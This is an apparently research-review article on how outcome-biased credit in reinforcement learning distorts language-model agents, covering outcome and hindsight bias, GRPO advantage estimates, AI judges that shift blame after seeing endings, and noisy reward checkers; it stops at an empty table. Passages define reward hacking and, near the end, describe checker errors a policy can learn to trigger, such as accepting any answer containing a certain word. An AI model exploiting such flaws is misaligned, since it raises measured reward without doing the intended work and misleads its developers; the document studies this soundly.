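# Policy distortions learned from outcome-biased credit

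## How the result of a run becomes credit for its decisions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error: the agent attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the attempt, and training makes the agent's actions more or less probable depending on the score. Developers now use it to train language models as agents that search the web, call software tools and write code over many steps. The learning signal an action receives is called its credit, or blame if it is negative. This signal usually comes from how the run ended, even though a run can fail after sound decisions or succeed after poor ones. Credit is outcome-biased when the result of a run influences it more than is warranted by what the result shows about the decision. An agent trained on such credit may learn habits that result more from luck than from the quality of its decisions.

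### Two tools and one unlucky run

Suppose an agent must export data every day and can call either of two tools, which cost the same. Tool A works 90% of the time and tool B works 60% of the time. On Monday the agent calls A and the export fails. On Tuesday it calls B and the export succeeds. What should a learner conclude from these two runs?

If the agent already knows the two rates, and failures occur independently, it should conclude nothing from Monday's and Tuesday's results and call A on Wednesday. If it estimates the rates from a log, the new results barely change them. A's rate goes from 90% (180 successes in 200 runs) to 89.6%, and B's from 60% (120 in 200) to 60.2%. If it has no log, Monday and Tuesday are its only evidence, and it may reasonably lean towards B until more runs come in. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) makes the same point with playing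 cards. Drawing from a deck of unknown make-up gives evidence about its share of red cards, but drawing with replacement from an ordinary deck does not, because the share is already known. A failure can also provide other information, such as an error message showing that A's server will be down all week.

Decision quality is how good a choice was given only what the agent knew when it chose. If the agent knew the rates, calling A on Monday was a good decision, even though the export failed. Decision analysts consider this elementary. Baron and Hershey quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who calls a decision "a bet" that should be judged by the stakes and the odds.

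### Outcome bias and hindsight bias in people

Outcome bias means rating a decision by how it turned out even though the result adds no information about the decision's quality. People do this even when they accept that they shouldn't. To isolate the bias, Baron and Hershey gave 20 students a series of medical decisions with the odds stated. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would lengthen his life but kills 8% of patients. His physician went ahead with it. The case had two versions, which differed only in whether the man recovered or died.

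On a scale from −3 to 3, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 points higher on average than the same decisions with bad endings. The experimenters later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had shown the bias too. Students might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, so a later experiment used money gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. The gap persisted, at about 10 points on a scale from −30 to 30. Ratings also depended on what the rejected gamble would have paid. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 692 people, which also found that outcomes affected how people rated decisions.

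Hindsight bias is a different error, in which people who know a result see it as more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the original experiments. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Some read only the passage. Others also read one ending presented as true, though in most groups it was false. In all 24 comparisons, the students who had read an ending thought it more probable than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The gap was still 9.2 points when people were told to answer as if they did not know the ending.

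Attempts to replicate this work have had mixed results. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. Fischhoff's exact figures therefore deserve less weight than the distinction he drew.

In the export example, a reviewer with hindsight bias looks back at Monday and decides that A was never very reliable, perhaps 70%. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts that A works 90% of the time but still rates the choice lower because of the outcome. Baron and Hershey stated the probabilities in their cases because doing so largely prevents hindsight bias but does not affect outcome bias.

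### What the training procedure computes

A training procedure assigns numbers to actions. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the standard ways of choosing those numbers.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. In a language-model agent, the model's weights encode this rule. A trajectory is the full record of one run: observations, actions and final result. A reward is a number that a step or a whole run earns, for example 1 if the export succeeded and 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward over the trajectories the policy produces. Nearly all the methods discussed below are policy-gradient methods. For each action in a sampled trajectory, they compute the change in the weights that would make the action more probable, then multiply that change by a number. The action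 becomes more probable if the number is positive and less probable if it is negative.

In the oldest version the multiplier is the total reward of the run. That is crude, because an action cannot have influenced rewards that came before it. A better multiplier is the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from a step to the end of the run:

G(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

Shen and colleagues prove that switching from the full return to the return-to-go leaves the expected update unchanged and removes only noise. Earlier rewards are already fixed when the action is chosen, so their contribution to the update averages to zero. For most agents, however, the switch makes no difference, because when the only reward arrives at the end and is not discounted, the return-to-go is the same at every step.

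The return-to-go says whether things went well after an action, and a learner needs to know whether they went better than usual. The advantage supplies the comparison:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average return when the policy acts as usual from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the average return when it first takes action a and then acts as usual. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose an agent calls tool A for half its exports and tool B for the other half, and that exports succeed 90% of the time with A and 60% with B. If success returns 1 and failure returns 0, V(s) is 0.75, so the advantage of calling A is 0.90 − 0.75 = +0.15 and the advantage of calling B is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. Luck in a single run doesn't affect these values, because they are averages over all possible outcomes. They come close to measuring decision quality, but they also depend on the policy's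 later behaviour, so a sensible step scores badly if the agent always mishandles the steps after it.

A single run shows only whether one export worked, not these averages. One way to estimate them is to train a second model, the critic, to predict the return from each situation. Shen and colleagues note that a critic roughly doubles the memory and computing needed and becomes unstable when rewards are rare or all-or-nothing. Another way, replay, is to restore a run to an earlier point and run it again, often with another action, to see what that action changed, but each replay requires a further run.

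*DeepSeekMath*, a paper on training language models for mathematics, introduced a cheaper substitute that has since spread to agents. In group-relative training (GRPO, for group relative policy optimization), the policy attempts the same task several times, and each run i receives the score

advantage of run i = (reward of run i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

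*DeepSeekMath* (2024) assigns this one number as the advantage of every token (word or fragment of a word) that the model wrote in the run. Suppose Monday's and Tuesday's exports form a group of two, with rewards of 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the run that called A scores −1 and the run that called B scores +1, although the true advantages have the opposite signs. Real groups are larger (64 attempts per question in the original work), and whether such errors cancel over many groups has to be calculated.

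### Three routes from result to credit

The simplest method is group-relative training, which uses the final results of several runs to compute one score for each run and assigns that score to everything the policy wrote in it. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as a common foundation of agent training. Most agents that search for information still rely on a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of a run, according to *KnowGPO* (2026).

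That number is less informative about any one step when the run is longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, reports that typical agent runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns, where a turn is one model response and the environment's reply. In one software-engineering set-up, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a run fails after one bad tool call at turn 3 and dozens of good ones afterwards, all of them receive the same penalty.

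The spread score identified good and bad steps poorly in two studies. In *CriticSearch*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the turns of 20 search runs in several ways and compared the scores with human annotations. Copying the final result to each turn agreed with the annotators least. *My FAULT* (2026) compares penalties in 300 failed training runs with an AI judge's choice of the decisive error. Group-relative credit did about as well as chance, as expected of a method that penalises every step equally. Neither standard of comparison is neutral, because outcomes influence how people rate decisions, as Baron and Hershey found, and the AI judge had read the failed runs through to the end.

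Alternatively, a judge, either a model or a person, can read the finished run and score each step. Zhang and colleagues use a language model that receives the question, the whole run and the correct answer, and labels each turn Good or Bad. The Good turns share one unit of credit equally, and the Bad turns get none. Training combines this credit with the group-relative score, and the judge's credit has a weight of one quarter in the best setting.

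*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that puts the realised outcome into the language model's prompt and has the model estimate how probable each earlier action was, given that outcome. The method compares this estimate with the probability the policy gave the action at the time to get a factor that scales the action's credit up or down. An older form of the method trained a separate model to make the estimate. The newer form prompts a language model instead, so any hindsight bias in that model passes into the credit.

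Designers show the judge how a run ended because doing so can improve the trained model. In the *CriticSearch* experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on final results answered an average of 35.3% of questions exactly right across four test sets. Adding a judge that saw the full run raised the average to 36.6%, and giving that judge the correct answer as well raised it to 38.4%. The experiments did not separate lucky runs from skilful ones, so they don't show how hindsight affects the credit given to a good decision that had an unlucky result.

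Later steps can also reveal what an earlier step was for. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) measures how far judges' rankings of actions move as they see more of a run. Actions moved an average of 1.95 places from a ranking based on the action and its history alone once the judges saw the immediate feedback, and 3.30 places once they saw everything. In one household task, a judge gave little credit to the preparations for heating a mug until the full run showed that the heating depended on them. Although some of the movement therefore reflects learning, some may be bias. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that showing AI judges the later steps, with nothing else changed, moved the blame towards the end of the run. An outcome-blind judge, who scores a step from what came before it without seeing later steps or the result, avoids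 that risk but loses evidence like that in the mug example.

Credit can also take the form of words. In systems such as Reflexion, ExpeL and ReasoningBank, a language model reads the record of a finished run, including its result, and writes a lesson. The system stores the lesson in memory and adds it to the agent's prompt on a later run. This changes the information the policy acts on but not the weights. ReasoningBank gives the model separate instructions for successes and failures, so the result determines what kind of lesson the model looks for before it has examined any decisions.

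*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this route on a problem very similar to the export problem. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, with recorded success rates of 80–93% for one and 50–70% for the other. A model wrote a lesson from a run in which the better tool had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then received the full log, which included every observation in the lesson, and named the tool it would call next. Across 11 models, the sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson in memory and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place.

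Outcome-biased credit could distort an agent's behaviour in several ways. The agent might keep taking an action that preceded a reward but did not cause it, which is called superstitious behaviour, or record the same mistake in writing as a false lesson. Blame for unlucky failures might make it too cautious, and credit for lucky wins might teach it to gamble. If judges place blame late in a run, the agent might improve its final steps without correcting the earlier error. Any of these distortions could combine with reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers meant it to measure. The evidence for them is uneven. Experimenters have measured biases in judges, theorists have derived consequences from the mathematics of learning, and researchers have observed behaviour in trained agents. Finding bias in a judge does not show that an agent trained on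 its scores behaves differently.

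## How judges move blame once they see the ending

A judge that scores the steps of a failed run has to decide which ones were at fault. This is hard for AI judges, and their answers depend on how much of the run they can see. In controlled experiments, showing judges later steps changed which step they blamed, and showing them how the runs ended changed how they ranked the runs.

### Finding the step at fault

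*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task of failure attribution, along with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction, with all earlier steps unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several, the earliest is the right answer. The definition concerns what would have happened, but the labels come from three experts who read the logs knowing that every run had failed. Labeling took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels.

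The best methods in that study named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted several of them directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest step accuracy on the benchmark's shorter logs (9 steps on average), at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest on the longer logs (29 steps on average), at 39.3%. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the longer logs but the right step in only 35.7%. The percentages for the longer logs are all multiples of 1/28, so a single log changes a score by 3.6 points and the ranking of the top models means little.

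Who&When Pro, a later benchmark described in *ReCast* (2026), does not rely on expert opinion. Its 12,326 failed runs began as successful ones. The designers inserted an error into each and kept only those that then failed, so they know which step was decisive. The inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes that agents make themselves.

### The same judge with and without the later steps

He and colleagues tested how later steps affect blame, using a method that doesn't require knowing the right answer. An agent read a bug report and searched a code repository for the files that needed changing. The judge, GPT-5.5, scored the agent's steps using the same criteria in two conditions, with and without access to the steps that followed the one it was scoring.

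Seeing the later steps moved the judge's blame later in 59 of 70 runs, left it unchanged in 10 and moved it earlier in one. The average shift was 0.537 of the run's length (95% confidence interval 0.459 to 0.610), or more than ten steps in a run of twenty. Blame can't move past the end of a run, so the judge without the later steps must have placed it, on average, within the first 46% of the run.

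He and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other judges on 23 of the runs. All three judges moved blame later, by 0.534 of the run for GPT-5.5, 0.435 for Qwen3.6-plus and 0.394 for Qwen3-coder-plus. The sample is too small to rule out real differences between the models.

When the judge could see everything, in 90% of runs it blamed a step that opened or revealed one of the files the agent was supposed to find, although only 41% of all steps did so. Among those steps, it favoured the later ones. Always choosing the last such step would have matched the judge's choice in 24% of runs, and always choosing the last step of the run would have matched it in 17%.

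### Why later steps distort the estimate

To explain the shift, He and colleagues define the effect of a step as

θ(a, a′) = E[Y(a′) − Y(a) | history before the step]

Y(a) is the result if the agent takes action a, and Y(a′) is the result if it takes a′ instead. E averages over everything that could happen afterwards. If the only reward comes at the end, θ is the difference between the two actions' advantages, which is the quantity training requires. The formula conditions only on the history. Later steps and the result are effects of the action, and a judge that conditions on them can go wrong in two ways.

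A judge that sees the ending can shift blame from an early mistake to a later one it caused. Suppose an agent opens the wrong folder at step 3, edits the wrong file at step 15 as a result, and fails. Judged only from the history up to step 3, opening that folder greatly lowered the chance of success. But once the judge takes the wrong edit as given, the run fails whichever folder the agent opened, so step 3 seems harmless and step 15 gets all the blame.

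Judges can also find connections that do not exist. Suppose a server outage occurs on 20% of days and makes either export tool fail, while on other days tool A fails 10% of the time and tool B 40%. The agent cannot foresee outages, so its choice of tool is unrelated to them. Among failed runs, however, outages account for 71% of A's failures and only 38% of B's, so a judge looking only at failures might conclude that calling A causes outages. Statisticians call a common effect of two causes a collider. Failure is a collider here, and selecting cases by a collider creates a false association between its causes.

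He and colleagues predicted from this reasoning that judges with a full view would blame later steps, and the experiment's results matched the prediction. The results do not rule out simpler explanations, such as a tendency to favour text near the end of the prompt. A judge can see later steps without making an error. It could use step 15 to understand what step 3 was for, then consider what else might have followed from step 3. It goes wrong when it treats what happened next as the only possible outcome.

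Some of the shift may also come from ambiguity in an instruction to find the step "at fault". A judge could take this to mean the step that caused this particular outcome, and would then be right to use everything that happened up to that outcome, as an accident investigator does with a crash. The judge could also take it to mean a decision that shouldn't be repeated, which depends on the decision's average effect.

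### What replay could not settle

In principle, replay can measure θ directly, and He and colleagues tried it. They restarted the agent from 190 points in 38 runs, for a total of 1,901 continuations that took 12.7 hours. Of the 190 estimated effects, 5.3% were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

The experiment could have detected only large effects, because each point had eight replays. If each replay were a pass or fail with even odds, the difference between two averages of eight would have a standard error of 0.25, so a step would have to change the success rate by about 50 percentage points to stand out. In half of the segments, all the replays scored the same. Most of the variation in results was between tasks, and little was between steps of the same task. He and colleagues doubt that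 more replays would solve the problem.

As a result, nobody knows which step mattered in any of these runs. The visibility experiment shows that seeing later steps changes which step a judge blames, but it doesn't show which of the judge's two verdicts was closer to the truth in a given run. The judge's choice differed from the step identified by the replay estimates 97.1% of the time. He et al. had planned to use this as evidence against the judge, but withdrew the argument because estimates that were mostly noise would differ from the judge's choice almost as often.

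### A judge that blamed too early

Judges can also place blame too early. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents that serve simulated airline and shop customers. Most failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up or handed the customer to a human when it could still have completed the task. No single step makes such a failure unavoidable, so the benchmark labels the point where the agent gave up, at the end of the run. A GPT-4o judge tended to blame an earlier root cause instead.

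A second judge, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, matched the label in 41% of failures on one set of airline runs and 5% on another. Naagarajan and Streif then added to its prompt that the decisive step in an omission is the point where the agent gives up, and agreement rose to 85% and 31%. A rule that always names the last step matched the label in 88% and 67% of failures on the same runs. On the longer logs in Who&When, the same rule is right in 12% of cases, against 8.8% for the best method in the original study.

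These results are compatible with the visibility experiment because He and colleagues compared a judge with itself, while Naagarajan and Streif compared judges with a label that is late by convention. A judge can place blame later when it sees more and still place it before the last step. But the effect of the prompt shows that where judges place blame depends heavily on how the instructions define fault, so a bias towards late steps is not a fixed property of AI judges.

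Naagarajan and Streif also checked how often a failure has a decisive step. After each change the agent made to the customer database, they tested whether the correct final state was still reachable. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained a step that made it unreachable. A judge that must name one step will name one even when there is no decisive step because the agent simply stopped trying. In the 66 failures that had one, the decisive step usually fell near the middle of the run, and naming the last step did little better than chance. The share of failures with a decisive step varied by task. For the same agent, it was 36% with airline customers and 2% with shop customers, and in a telecom version with another agent it was 87%.

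### Telling the judge the verdict

In these experiments, the result came with the steps that led to it. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Agents received code with an unfixed bug and wrote a test meant to detect it. Running the test on the buggy code immediately showed whether the test failed, as it should, ran without failing, or did not run. A hidden check counted the test as good only if it passed once the real fix was in place and still failed after an unrelated change. Of 1,255 runs, 208 met this standard.

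The main judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rated the quality of the work on five scales. Yan and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) to measure how well its ratings separated good runs from bad ones. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good run scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation.

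| What the judge saw | AUC | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The run alone | 0.728 | |
| The run and the verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |
| The run and the reference fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
| The run without tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |

For the larger judge, only the verdict made a clear difference. A 14-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring also gained 0.071 from it. Without the reasoning, a version of the smaller model lost 0.047 when the tool outputs were missing, so the larger judge may not be typical in doing about as well without them.

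Using the verdict makes sense if the judge is meant to predict which tests are good. Every test that met the hidden standard had run and failed on the buggy code, but so had 514 of the 1,047 bad ones. Ranking the runs by that fact alone puts a good run ahead of a bad one in 533 of 1,047 comparisons and ties the rest, for an AUC of about 0.75.

The criteria covered the quality of the work, which was the same in both conditions. The informed judge's scores rose or fell partly because they reflected the verdict. When Yan and colleagues put the uninformed judge's score and the verdict into one statistical model, the informed judge's score added nothing detectable. Training methods such as *CriticSearch* add a judge's credit to a score based on the final result, so if the judge knows that result, it can be counted twice in the training signal.

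### Changing only the ending

Yan and colleagues gave the judge only true verdicts, but isolating outcome bias requires attaching good and bad endings to the same decision, as Baron and Hershey did. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports such a test on 62 supervisors of trainee doctors. The supervisors scored diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases, each with two versions that differed only in the last sentence. The average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. On this scale, 5 or below means insufficient.

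Language models show related effects. Nakayashiki describes a 2024 study in which Almeida and colleagues repeated an experiment on hindsight in judgements of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. Those models are now several generations old, but Nakayashiki also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models' judgements shifted when they saw a patient's complete clinical timeline. Both studies tested single judgements of written cases, not judgements of agent runs.

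Hindsight can also enter through the record a judge reads. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examines medical benchmarks built from hospital discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay. Language models did much better at diagnosis with these summaries than with a reconstruction of what was known when the patient arrived. The gap is an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, since the two texts may differ in other ways. An agent's raw log avoids this problem because the system writes it during the run, but a summary written afterward could contain hindsight. A judge reading such a summary would not be outcome-blind even if it omitted the final result.

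### Judging the reply or checking the steps

A judge that sees only the end of a run may have no information about the agent's decisions. Mohammadi (2026) demonstrated this in *trajectory-judge* with a simulated support desk. A scripted agent handled refund requests without error, and a program then made copies of its runs with one fault in each. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. One such fault was issuing a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible.

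A judge built on a 14-billion-parameter model read the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching faultless runs equally often because the request and reply were the same in both. Mohammadi calls the difference between the two rates paired discrimination, and here it was zero. On a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of the faults, and the difference was still zero.

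The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults of these four kinds and none of 100 faultless runs. In 125 of the 200 faulty runs, the case still ended with the correct refund or referral, so the judge recognised bad decisions despite good results. The instructions also mattered, because paired discrimination fell from 1.00 to 0.69 when the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply.

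The setting was favourable, because a written procedure listed the required steps and most of the faults plainly broke it. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged 397 of the 400 runs, good and bad alike. Mohammadi also used a language model as the agent in 60 runs. Automatic checks flagged 13 of these, and the judge that checked each step caught only 6 of the 13.

### How much weight a result deserves

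Most judges have no written procedure to check against. If a judge cannot tell from the step itself whether a decision was good, the result is evidence, and ignoring it would be a mistake. This is the main objection to treating every use of outcomes as a bias. Bayes' rule says how much the evidence should count:

P(good | failure) / P(bad | failure) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(failure | good) / P(failure | bad)]

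The first ratio on the right is the judge's opinion before it sees the result, expressed as odds. The second, called the likelihood ratio, compares how often good and bad decisions fail.

Suppose a judge has the success rates of the two export tools, 90% and 60%, but not which rate belongs to which tool, so it gives A an even chance of being the better one. The better tool fails 10% of the time and the worse one 40%, so if A fails, the likelihood ratio is 1/4 and the chance that A was the right choice falls from 50% to 20%. If A succeeds, the ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and the chance rises to 60%.

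A judge that has read a long log has less reason to change its mind after one failure. If the log makes it 99.9% sure that A is the better tool, one failure lowers this only to 99.6%. The result is also weak evidence when outcomes depend mostly on luck. If good decisions fail 50% of the time and bad ones 55%, a failure lowers the probability that a decision was good from 50% to only 48%.

The judge must also be clear about what the result is evidence of. A failure on Monday may reveal an outage that the agent could not have foreseen. That is a reason to avoid A on Tuesday, but it does not make Monday's choice worse. Nakayashiki's experiment with written lessons partly separates these two inferences. In its tasks, the better tool stayed ahead by at least 10 percentage points even after one more failure. Half of the tasks had a note in the log that failures were independent, so one failure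 had no bearing on the next run. The lesson from an unlucky failure still increased choices of the worse tool by 4.2 percentage points in those tasks. Where the log had no information about independence, the increase was 18.1 points, some of which may reflect a reasonable suspicion that the tool was broken.

Outcome bias is giving a result more weight than the likelihood ratio allows. A judge whose confidence in A falls from 50% to 5% after A fails is acting as if the ratio were 1/19 instead of 1/4. A judge can make this error by counting the same evidence several times. For example, a single failed export might produce an error message, an apology in the final reply and a failed check at the end. A judge that treats these as three independent signs will apply the 1/4 ratio three times and conclude that the chance A was the right choice is 1.5%, when it should be 20%. Judges that see all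 of a long run are especially prone to this, because one failure can leave many traces.

When a judge weights outcomes correctly, its errors also cancel on average. Before the export, the judge with no log should expect a failure 25% of the time and a success 75% of the time. Its confidence in A will fall to 20% after a failure and rise to 60% after a success, so the weighted average is 50%, where it started. If the judge overreacts to failures and drops to 5%, the average falls to 46%, and it marks decisions down overall even though the agent is choosing no worse than before.

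## When luck averages out of training and when it does not

Training combines credit from thousands of runs, so the credit for any one run can be wrong as long as the errors cancel over many runs, as they do with the simplest kind of outcome-based credit. An agent scored only on whether its exports succeed will, on average, move towards the better of the two export tools, even though luck often rewards the worse one. This is the best reason not to worry about outcome-biased credit.

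### An update that is right on average

Suppose the agent calls each tool half the time and the learner subtracts the mean reward, 0.75, from each reward. A success then counts as +0.25 and a failure as −0.75, whichever tool the agent called.

| What happens | Share of runs | Credit | Policy moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45% | +0.25 | A |
| A fails | 5% | −0.75 | B |
| B succeeds | 30% | +0.25 | B |
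| B fails | 20% | −0.75 | A |

Luck pushes 35% of the updates in the wrong direction, but the other 65% outweigh them. The average credit equals the true advantage, which is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = +0.15 for calling A and 0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.75 = −0.15 for calling B.

The number of runs needed to average out luck depends on how noisy the updates are. Let θ be the log-odds of calling A, ln(P(A)/P(B)), which is zero when both tools are equally likely. Before scaling by the learning rate, one run changes θ by half the credit if the agent called A and by minus half the credit if it called B. This change has a mean of +0.075 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so the update from a single run is unreliable. The average update points the wrong way less than 2% of the time over 32 runs and about once in 10,000 times over 100 runs.

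Comparing runs within a group has a similar effect. Among groups in which the agent calls each tool once, A fails and B succeeds 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.6), and both runs get credit with the wrong sign, as they did on Monday and Tuesday. A succeeds and B fails 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4), and both runs get credit with the right sign. In the remaining groups, both runs end the same way and neither gets credit. If both runs call the same tool and only one succeeds, the positive and negative scores cancel because they apply to the same choice.

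*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) proves a general version of this result for agents that take many steps. Luck determines which tool calls fail, but it affects the agent's choices only through what the agent observes, and training adjusts only the probabilities of the agent's own actions. If the learner compares each run with the average of the other runs in its group, the expected update is exactly the gradient of the true success rate. Including the run itself in the average shrinks the expected update, to 7/8 of its size in a group of eight, but does not change its direction. The proof does not cover GRPO's further step of dividing by the group's standard deviation.

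Sakib also measured how much luck affects a tool-using agent's rewards. A 2-billion-parameter model handled simulated back-office requests with 13 tools, and each eligible call had a 25% chance of a fault such as an outage or an outdated reading. To separate luck from the policy's own variation, Sakib ran the model eight times under each of eight fixed sets of faults. Luck explained 33% to 38% of the variance in rewards at the start of training and 44% to 53% at the end. The agents still learned, and those trained with independent faults in every run later completed 61.8% of test tasks under faults, compared with 56.4% for agents trained without faults.

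### A judge swayed by the result

The argument extends to a judge with outcome bias. Let q(a) be the true probability that action a succeeds, and let R be the actual result, 1 or 0. Suppose the judge knows q(a) but lets the result pull its score by a weight w between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − w) × q(a) + w × R

Since R averages q(a), the score also averages q(a), whatever the weight. With w = 0.5, the judge gives a call to A 0.95 if it succeeds and 0.45 if it fails. A call to B gets 0.80 or 0.30. The judge has outcome bias, because it scores the same decision 0.5 higher when it ends well and rates a lucky B above an unlucky A. Over many runs, though, A still averages 0.9 and B 0.6, so the bias in individual judgements becomes noise in the training signal.

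The variance of the score for a given action is w² × q(a) × (1 − q(a)). For A this is 0.0225 when w = 0.5 and 0.09 when the score is just the result. A judge that gives outcomes half the weight therefore still assigns credit less noisily than the outcomes themselves would, as long as its probabilities are right.

That proviso is demanding. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that reward noise with a mean of zero leaves the basic policy-gradient update unbiased, and that the variance it adds shrinks in proportion to the number of runs. They also analyse rewards that are systematically too high or too low for some actions. The expected squared error of the update is then

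variance of one run's update / number of runs + (size of the bias)²

More runs reduce only the first term. If a judge marks every call to A down by 0.4 because A's logs are hard to follow, A averages 0.5 instead of 0.9, while B averages 0.6. Training will then favour B, and further runs will only make the wrong preference more certain.

### Reading results as verdicts

One number summarises how informative results are about decisions. Treat a success as a verdict that the decision was good and a failure as a verdict that it was bad. The true-positive rate is how often good decisions succeed, and the false-positive rate is how often bad ones do. Youden's index, a standard measure from medical testing, is the difference:

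J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

For the export tools, J = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. A decision's average reward is the false-positive rate, plus J if the decision was good. Subtracting a baseline removes the part that good and bad decisions share, so only J affects what the agent learns. If good decisions always succeeded and bad ones always failed, J would be 1 and the average change in θ would be 0.25. With the real tools, the average change is 0.075, so the agent learns in the right direction but at 30% of the speed.

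Luck alone cannot make J negative. If a good decision is one with a higher chance of success in a given situation, it succeeds more often by definition. But J can be very small. Suppose one choice early in a long run raises the chance of success from 48% to 50%. The learner needs about 10,000 runs through that choice for the average update to be two standard errors above zero, compared with about 30 for the export tools. He et al. used eight replays per point and could not find the decisive steps that way.

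Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J governs group-relative training when a checker makes random errors. In the simplest version, a model gives either a good or a bad answer, and the probability p of a bad one changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, bad answers die out. If J is zero, nothing changes on average, and if J is negative, bad answers take over.

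To test this, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly corrupted the unit test verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems. Each result below is an average of five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
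| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicted. The model improved slightly at J = 0 but failed almost completely at J = −0.1, although part of that drop may come from long, unfinished answers, which automatically scored zero.

Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects the rate of learning but not the final result, as long as J is positive. Their experiment supports the claim about speed better than the claim about the final result, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. Their theory also has an exception when developers add a penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, as they often do. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J moves that balance towards worse answers,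 so longer training alone will not recover the loss.

In the two rows with J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting correct ones, which fits the equation. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, most attempts are wrong, so a checker that accepts 70% of wrong programs produces widely varying rewards. Their standard deviation is 0.44, compared with 0.19 for the checker that only rejects correct programs. Group-relative training divides by the standard deviation, so the useful part of the update is less than half as large as with the other checker.

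Milder noise can be almost harmless. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, twice with each kind of reward. Accurate rewards raised accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. Flipping 10% of the verdicts (J = 0.8) preserved 91% of that gain in one run and 106% in the other. When Hou used the same faulty checker to pick one answer out of 32, it preserved only 57% of the possible gain. Training averages over many verdicts, but any wrongly accepted answer can be chosen when the checker picks just one.

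Hou also tried rewarding only the answer's format. The checker was consistent, and the model learned to use the format 97% of the time, but only 16% to 30% of the gain in accuracy remained.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A random error is equally likely for all correct answers, and equally likely for all incorrect ones, whatever else the agent writes. A systematic error depends on something in the agent's output that a policy can learn to change. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on sums of decimal numbers, starting with a perfect checker and adding one error at a time, such as accepting any answer that contained a certain word. The table gives the share of test questions that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly after training.

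| Error added to the checker | Correct after training |
|---|---|
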